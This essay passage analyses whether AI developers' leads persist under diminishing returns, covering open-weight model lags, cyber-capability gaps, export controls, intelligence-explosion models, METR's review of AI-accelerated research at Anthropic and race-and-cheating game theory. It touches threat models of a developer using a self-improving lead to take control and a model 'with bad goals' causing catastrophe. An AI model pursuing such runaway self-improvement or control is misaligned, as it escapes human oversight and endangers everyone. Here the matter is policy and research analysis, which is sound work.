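Here C₀ is the starting compute, and g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's spending. A is 1070 and α is 0.155, as in the scaling law.

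| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | $12,700 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The leader's reducible loss halves every 1.7 years and the follower's every 3.3 years. At first the leader's loss falls faster and the gap widens. Before long the leader has little loss left to remove, while the follower is still removing a good deal, and the gap narrows. It peaks when both losses are falling at the same rate:

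t = ln[ln(g_h · g_a · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_a)] / (α · ln g_i)

With these growth rates, the gap peaks at t ≈ 3.3 years, counted from when the follower's budget could last buy a state-of-the-art model. For $1,000 that was 2017, so the gap should have peaked around 2020. Murray's article for MIT's business school, *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years, which doesn't match the formula. With the exponent of 0.057 from Kaplan's older scaling law, returns diminish more slowly and the peak comes after about nine years, which Gundlach rounds to ten.

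The last row of the table is unrealistic, because $113 trillion is about what the whole world produces in a year. The leader would have to stop multiplying its spending long before then. But when Gundlach and colleagues let spending growth slow or stop after five years, the gap hardly changed, because by then the extra money was buying very little.

A gap of 0.01 is harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would have to read to tell, with 95 percent reliability, which of two models predicts it better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 220, still less than a page, after 20 years. The observer has to know the probability each model gave to every token, so a human reader would need far more text. But even a gap that looks negligible on a chart of losses is a real difference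 in how well the models predict.

Most people pay to use models rather than train them, and for them the gap should close faster. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can afford a fixed price per token, and conservatively estimate that the same money runs a model nine times as large each year. By Hoffmann's rule, training text should grow in proportion to model size, so a model nine times as large takes about 81 times as much compute to train. The user's purchasing power therefore grows faster than the leader's spending, and the user can soon afford the best model, provided that the leader sells it. Scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, fit this account. The gap between the best model at any price and the best one costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then shrank. When Gundlach and colleagues instead compared models by number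 of parameters, the gap seemed steady or growing.

### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Developers' losses converge because loss has a floor, which the leader reaches sooner but can't go below. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap also closes on every bounded measure, as long as more compute never makes the score worse. For example, an exam score can't exceed 100 percent, so two developers whose compute keeps growing will end up with practically the same score, even if one developer's compute grows much faster.

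On an unbounded measure, it depends on how fast the measure grows. Suppose the two developers have a^t and b^t units of effective compute after t years, with b larger than a. The logarithms of these amounts are t · log a and t · log b, which move further apart every year. Taking the logarithm again gives log t + log log a and log t + log log b. The difference between those is constant, because log t appears in both. So if ability grew exactly as log log C, where C is effective compute, the leader would stay ahead by the same amount forever. The gap closes only if ability grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that ability divided by log log C tends towards zero. (The proof requires a well-behaved measure, one whose growth relative to log log C does not keep speeding up and slowing down.)

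Hardly any measure people use grows as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.26 when compute increases a million-fold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations. Elo ratings and the number of nines of reliability rise roughly in line with log C, so a leader that keeps outspending its rival pulls further ahead each year. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, the leader in Gundlach's model would gain about 134 points a year on the follower at chess, at least until the leader approached perfect play. Under the formula for compounding errors, time horizons rise as a power of compute, so the lead on that measure grows exponentially.

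Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use the same AI agents. One checks the agent's code at regular intervals and wants it to be right as often as possible. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate. To compare them, Fogelson's team projected METR's time horizons forward from GPT-4 in March 2023, when the leader and a fixed-budget developer supposedly stood level. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and the follower moves along the same path at 55 percent of the leader's speed. Their assumptions give these figures:

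| Years since 2023 | Leader's 50% horizon | Follower's 50% horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 7 | 400 hours | 9 hours | 99% | 87% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

If the first engineer checks the code after every hour's worth of work, the leader's model is 33 points better after four years but less than 3 points better after ten. For the second engineer, the leader's model can by then handle tasks more than 200 times as long. Fogelson and colleagues call the projection stylised, and horizons have recently grown much faster than it assumes. But both engineers are comparing the same two models, so a chart that shows convergence can't settle whether the leader still has an advantage unless someone first decides which engineer's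 wishes matter more.

The theory does not cover positional payoffs, which go to whoever ranks highest. It compares measures that depend only on a developer's own compute, but rank also depends on everyone else's. Suppose a government awards a contract to the model with the best score. The leader wins whether it is ahead by ten points or a hundredth of a point, and its lead keeps shrinking but never disappears. A rival can also win the whole contract by spending slightly more. Chance makes such contests less all-or-nothing, as it does in chess.

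### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models provide the best evidence on how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI compared them with the best closed models on the ECI for every day from January to late May 2026. On average, they performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and the gap in scores was 8 points. The four-month figure counts an open-weight model as level unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

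*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier leading open-weight releases were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out.

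These figures depend on the choice of index. On another index from Artificial Analysis, Moonshot had nearly caught up when Kimi K3.1 Pro first became available in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and cost twice as much.

Two things suggest that the true lag is longer than the measured one. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. Comparisons also leave out models that closed developers have not released. If a company trains a model in March and sells it in September, it has had the model's capabilities for six months longer than these figures show.

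Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind on hacking than on general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

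One would expect this pattern if followers catch up sooner on short tasks than on long ones. AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for one step or the ability to keep going. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with Moonshot's release, ten weeks later, of a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But most of those benchmarks didn't test hacking, and the October estimate for hacking agrees with the lower end of Amodei's range.

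It is unclear whether followers are gaining ground. On one chart, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag falls from almost 10 months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in mid-2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the lag moves in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out how it was done and catch up. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they regard as the first reliable agent. They conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each cycle, but three cycles and hand-picked benchmarks are a weak basis for a forecast. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

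None of this directly tests Gundlach's model, because open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. A fixed-budget developer that moved at 55 percent of the leader's speed would fall more than five months further behind every year. That would have added well over a year to the lag since early 2023, but the lag hasn't grown by anything like that much, so the companies behind these models have evidently been raising their spending too. Models that people can run on their own hardware provide a closer test. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year, though well-funded companies had usually paid to train the small models.

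A lag that stays constant in months can still grow when measured in task length. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer four months behind can automate tasks less than half as long as the leader can. When the leader can automate 40-hour tasks, the follower can automate tasks of about 18 hours. A year later, the leader can automate tasks of about 400 hours and the follower about 185, so the difference has grown from about half a working week to more than five working weeks.

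### How followers keep up, and what could stop them

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with so much less compute could stay close to the leaders. They could find better methods themselves, but experiments also take compute, and the richest companies can pay researchers the most. They could also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. But leaders can copy followers too, and a follower still needs months to train its own version while the leader keeps advancing.

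The most helpful method is probably distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the compute needed substantially, but by less than a factor of ten. A much smaller copy also loses some ability. DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8 percent of AIME problems, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. A follower also needs access to the leader's model, and the leader can withdraw that access by keeping its best models in-house or selling them only to chosen customers.

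Gundlach's model assumes that everyone benefits from new algorithms, but companies keep many of them secret. Suppose the follower's algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.67 a year, half the leader's pace on a logarithmic scale. The gap in loss then peaks after about four years at 0.34, instead of 0.20 with full sharing. After ten years it is still 0.21, more than twice as large as with full sharing. Fogelson and colleagues are right that bounded measures eventually converge if some progress still spreads, but a leader might need only a few years to turn its advantage into something permanent.

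Some methods also save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. One is the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Fogelson and colleagues treat such methods as if they increased the leader's growth in spending. The follower still catches up on bounded measures, but later, and it falls behind faster on unbounded ones. Even without secrecy or such methods, the follower catches up slowly. In the original model, the gap takes eight years to shrink back to its size after the first year.

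The theory also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning lets them acquire skills that the text does not contain, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their results hold in that case. Reinforcement learning may favour the leaders. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could dominate by training continually on feedback from their users, which companies do not receive when they give their models away for others to run.

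A leader can keep multiplying its spending only while customers pay for the result. Many customers resemble the first software engineer. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that using the best AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. Other customers do pay for the best models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding agent in May 2025. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If such tasks ran out, the leaders would have much less reason to outspend everyone else, and their followers could catch up more easily.

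### Monopoly or proliferation

Diminishing returns offer some protection against one company or government gaining control over everyone else, provided the abilities that matter for control have an upper limit. Lynch told Murray that scale is "a short-term strategy", because the advantage it gives soon fades. A company whose customers can switch to a nearly equal model can't charge whatever it likes or dictate how people use AI. Where there are continuing benefits from handling longer tasks or playing more strongly, the protection is much weaker, and an owner of vast computing power could keep abilities that nobody else can afford.

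As cheaper models catch up, dangerous abilities spread too. Much of the harm depends on whether a model passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once cheap models pass it, the leader's having a better model does not help. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its users and ban some of them, but nobody can do this once people have downloaded a model. Other dangers have no such threshold. The number of targets an attacker can hit has no obvious ceiling, and getting past an active defender depends on which side has the better system.

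Diminishing returns don't settle whether it is safer to have many capable models or a few, and Fogelson and colleagues leave the question open. The answer depends on how things go wrong. If a single model with bad goals is enough to cause a catastrophe, every additional developer at the frontier adds to the risk. If well-behaved models can protect people against badly behaved ones, having many may be safer, because the outcome depends on the average model rather than the worst.

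Gundlach and colleagues call the years when the leaders' advantage is large a "governance window", in which a government can regulate a few companies and those companies can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. A small group can also accumulate power during those years. For hacking, AISI's figures suggest that defenders with access to the best closed models have only four to seven months to prepare for each new ability. American policy made little use of the window at first. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

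Convergence also affects how well export controls work. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, hoping that less compute will mean less capable AI. Suppose the controls leave a country with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have. If its spending stays fixed and shared progress makes its compute 3.9 times as effective each year, it reaches any given threshold about 20 months later. If it also raises its spending as fast as the leader in Gundlach's model, the delay is about ten months. Controls therefore delay a country from reaching a threshold ability but don't prevent it. They can have a lasting effect if the country wants AI that can do the longest tasks or hack better than any other, since it will always be behind on those if it never makes up the missing compute.

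Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without export controls on chips, so it doesn't show what the controls achieved. China has also obtained some compute by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Epoch AI thinks the lag is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres that Chinese companies can't match. It is much less sure what will happen once China makes more of its own chips.

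Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute become weaker as algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues point to the American threshold of 10^26 operations and the European threshold of 10^25. If algorithms improve 2.8 times a year, then in a little over two years it will take only 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would subject more developers to the rules. Gundlach and colleagues suggest regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead. That would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also slow the shared progress that keeps followers close to the leaders.

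## Can AI that improves AI escape diminishing returns?

Gundlach's team assumed that algorithms become 2.8 times as effective every year, however capable AI becomes. That assumption is unsafe once AI does part of the research, because better AI can find better algorithms, which make still better AI. In the extreme case, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could also design better machines. Good expected the result to be an "intelligence explosion". *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off such an explosion.

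Research also has diminishing returns, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. The loop of AI improving AI speeds up only if each improvement adds more research than the next one requires.

### A model of the loop

Economists describe the returns to research with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency, S, is how much ability a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. Cumulative effort, E, is all the research done so far, not the research done in one year. If both start at 1, then

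S = E^r

To isolate the feedback, suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each month is proportional to software efficiency, S.

Now suppose cumulative effort has just doubled. Doubling it again takes twice as much research as last time, but the AI researchers are getting through 2^r times as much each month. The new doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7 that is 23 percent longer. At r = 1.2 it is 13 percent less. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this long:

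| Doubling of cumulative effort | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 15 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 5th | 28 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10th | 78 months | 12 months | 3 months |

Doublings of the software itself follow the same pattern. Each takes 35 percent longer than the last when r = 0.7 and 11 percent less time when r = 1.2.

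At r = 1.2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. No real process can do that, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before then. r might fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow. Growth might also be limited by the time each round of AI improving AI takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. The model assumes that every discovery helps with the next one immediately, whereas a real developer may need months to train a new system before it can do any research. Growth can only become infinite if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it stayed at three months, an r above 1 would still produce faster-than-exponential growth, but that growth would not become infinite at any finite date.

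### How large is r?

The best-known evidence on research returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the amount of research behind it. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their chips about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but this took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell 18-fold.

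Other fields look similar. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.

These figures show that ideas get harder to find, but they don't show that r is below 1. Chip capacity that doubles every two years doubles about 21 times in 43 years, while an 18-fold increase in research is about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of chip capacity, so r is about 5. This assumes that yearly and cumulative effort grew at the same rate, which is roughly true when effort grows steadily. Research productivity in Bloom's sense falls whenever a steady growth rate takes more and more research, which happens at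 r = 5 as well as at r = 0.5. Chips are a poor model for a fast loop, though, because every new generation needs new factories.

Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in AI software. Later that year, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. They started with Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.4 for image-recognition programs. They raised it to include improvements that such data leave out, and lowered it because a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing the number of experiments. Their median was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

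They spread their probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which implies about a 58 percent chance that r starts above 1. This estimate rests partly on judgment. Historical data can't narrow the range much because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips in the same years, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains.

### Arguments for and against an explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that using intelligence to build better minds would bring strong returns in further intelligence. Much of his argument concerns human evolution. Brains grew several-fold over a few million years, and the later steps toward human intelligence do not seem to have needed exponentially more natural selection than the earlier ones. Evolution also lacked a feedback that an AI improving AI would have, because smarter apes did not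 make natural selection any better at improving brains.

This is some evidence that returns don't collapse just above the level of an ape. But we can't infer much about r from it, because nobody knows how to convert generations of selection into units of research effort, and progress that was easy for evolution up to the human level could still become hard beyond it.

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with people who expect an explosion, because their prediction requires growth that is both extremely fast and sustained. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives a good example of how such extrapolations fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population, which had been growing faster and faster. The curve reached infinity in 2026,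 but population growth slowed.

That is a fair warning against assuming any trend will continue forever. But Thorstad argues against a claim about machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and the risks don't require machines that capable. If AI-driven progress sped up for two years and then stalled, it could still put one developer far ahead of the others. Thorstad also wrote before there was much AI-driven progress to observe, so the argument had to rely on analogies with drugs, crops and chips.

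Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses data on AI itself to estimate that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects progress that is extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but sees no sign of runaway progress. He says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. Noah Smith, who published the essay, called it well argued but dependent on many assumptions, and remained agnostic.

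Naam's supporting argument that sustaining the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources depends on the choice of axes. Benchmark indices such as the ECI rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so equal steps on the index represent equal multiples of software efficiency. If software efficiency S equals E^r, where E is research effort, then log S = r · log E, and a chart of the index against research effort flattens out for every value of r, even r = 5. A chart can distinguish a strong loop from a weak one only if it plots the logarithms of both software efficiency and research effort, which makes the slope of the line r.

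Charts of AI capability over time can't settle the matter either, because they don't show how much of the progress came from AI's own research. The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. Forum commenter dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that a straight line on a capability index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons.

These objections don't refute the estimate of five to ten, which comes from a model of the loop, not from the shape of a curve. But the loop may be much weaker when measured while people still do essential research than it would be without them, because the last human steps slow everything else. And Naam was writing in September 2026, before outsiders had seen scores for Anthropic's unreleased models.

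Experts who follow this evidence closely still disagree. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November. They discussed the chance of AI improving AI in a loop, which Erdil defined as one that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too thin to support a higher figure, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. Both agreed that the difference matters less than it seems, since even Erdil's odds are high enough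 to make a plan necessary.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

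METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

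The size of the speed-up depends on the baseline as much as on the recent scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress became 90 percent faster starting in April 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models. If Anthropic missed that earlier gain, as nostalgebraist suspects, part of the recent doubling in its pace is catching up. Otherwise, Anthropic has doubled a pace that was already fast. METR lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason its estimate could be too high.

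It is also uncertain when the pace changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the scores of released models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the unreleased models. But dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a pace about 1.6 times the old one also fits well.

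Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers can't check why METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

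A doubling of progress would mean that AI has made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.) Growth in effective compute comes partly from training compute, which METR does not think sped up, and partly from better algorithms. If the two contributed equally before the speedup, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.

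Better algorithms in turn come from researchers and the chips they use to test ideas. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same growth in chips, making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final guess is that about ten times as much labour is needed, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

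Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out one input. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test would want more compute for experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

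Tripling the pace takes about 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but three times as much is enough if research compute also triples. When Tadepalli allows for such an expansion, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. Outsiders can't confirm whether Anthropic expanded its research compute this way. Hiring may also have contributed. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor.

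Even the lower estimates would be surprising, since Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 15 to 30 percent. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold soon, and Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

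METR's finding does not mean that AI can run the loop alone. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life".

### From better models to more research and back

METR measured fast AI progress, but not whether that progress feeds a self-accelerating loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what METR's findings imply about such a loop, which he splits into three links: better models do more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Weakness in any of these links can stop the acceleration.

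The evidence changed Davidson's mind most about how much research labour better models provide. If METR is right, useful research labour at Anthropic rose very quickly, while capability scores rose by only two years' worth of ordinary progress. Davidson had expected such a rise in labour to require a much larger improvement in the models. In the simple model above, doubling software efficiency doubles research labour. Davidson's reading suggests that it may more than double it, presumably because better software makes each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run.

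He learned least about whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. An AI researcher may think of a hundred promising changes in an afternoon, but testing them means training models, and only so many fit on the available chips. On the most pessimistic view, extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. The doubling at Anthropic counts against that view but is compatible with a milder one, which Davidson finds more plausible, that labour can raise the pace to several times today's before the lack of chips limits it.

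In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the labour while the number of chips stays fixed multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the labour, the loop accelerates only if r, measured against total effort, is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The image-recognition figure of 1.4 is too low, but it would be enough if each doubling of efficiency produced about two and a half times as much labour. (Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a discount for fixed compute, so it shouldn't be discounted again.) A large enough increase in labour from better models can therefore make up for the fixed number of chips, provided that labour can keep replacing experiments at the same rate. If it can't, the formula overstates research effort.

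Another difficulty is that some algorithms only help in very large training runs. A developer that could not keep enlarging its runs would never discover them, or would gain little from them. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which is weak evidence against these worries. But METR was not confident, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Davidson also became slightly more optimistic about how much progress a given research effort brings. METR thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, so some progress had become easier to make. A sceptic who accepts that progress doubled but doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up has to conclude that research became more productive, unless hiring or growth in experiment compute also sped up a lot. Tadepalli and dprkay raise those exceptions.

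Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way", which seems right. The doubling occurred while Anthropic was still adding people and chips, but the claim about an explosion is that the loop would keep speeding up with the chips fixed. One year of faster growth can't show whether r is above 1, since a large one-time increase in research labour would also speed up growth.

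Such an increase can matter a great deal even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7, cumulative effort has been doubling every year, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. The next doubling takes about five weeks. Each later doubling takes longer, but nearly four years pass before one takes a year again. By then software is about 215 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 4.5 times without the jump. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) has come to doubt that the debate about AI safety should centre on an explosion.

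### What happens to a lead

For competition between developers, though, it matters a great deal whether r is above or below 1. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and neither learns from the other. The simple model, with a first doubling of cumulative effort that takes the leader a year, gives the leader's software efficiency as a multiple of the follower's:

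| Time | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| After 5 years | 1.14 | 1.41 | 2.7 |
| After 7 years | 1.11 | 1.41 | 23 |

A six-month lead matters less every year if r is 0.7, but it grows into a very large advantage if r is 1.2, because the leader uses each improvement to make the next one sooner.

Diminishing returns elsewhere in the chain do not prevent this. Suppose better software provides all of the 90-fold increase in effective compute that each halving of the reducible loss requires. Each halving then takes less than half as long as the one before if r is 1.2, but almost seven times as long if r is 0.7. The law relating compute to loss is the same in both cases, but AI research supplies the effective compute at different speeds.

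In practice, the follower would narrow the gap somewhat by copying the leader's methods and distilling its models. But a leader whose self-improvement loop was speeding up would have a reason to keep its best model for its own research, and rivals couldn't distill a model they had no access to.

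## Do diminishing returns make developers and states less likely to race or break agreements?

Diminishing returns make an agreement easier to keep when rewards level off along with ability, but they do little when the reward goes to whoever is ahead. Suppose rival developers agree to limit the computing power they train with, and one of them considers exceeding the limit in secret. The breach pays if

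(1 − d) · G > d · F

where d is the chance that the others detect it, G is what the cheat gains if they don't, and F is the penalty if they do. To deter a breach, d therefore has to be at least G / (G + F).

Suppose breaking an agreement gives a developer ten times as much compute. By Hoffmann's scaling law, this cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent. If the error rate falls in proportion, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, a model that got 5 percent of its tasks wrong now gets 3.5 percent wrong. If a perfect model would earn $100 billion and earnings are proportional to accuracy, the developer's earnings rise from $95 billion to $96.5 billion. If a developer that is caught loses this gain and pays a $10 billion penalty, a detection chance of about 13 percent is enough to deter the breach.

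Now suppose two evenly matched developers compete for a $100 billion prize that goes to the one with the better model. If breaking the agreement raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 percent to 100 percent, its expected gain is $50 billion, and the chance of detection must be at least 83 percent to deter it. If the contest involves as much luck as chess, ten times the compute raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 80 percent. The expected gain is then $30 billion, and the required chance of detection is 75 percent. The model improves by the same amount in all three cases.

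This calculation assumes that someone can impose the penalty. Nobody can penalize a developer that has used its lead to take control of everyone else, so the others have to detect a breach while they can still respond.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much care developers take when they have no agreement. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

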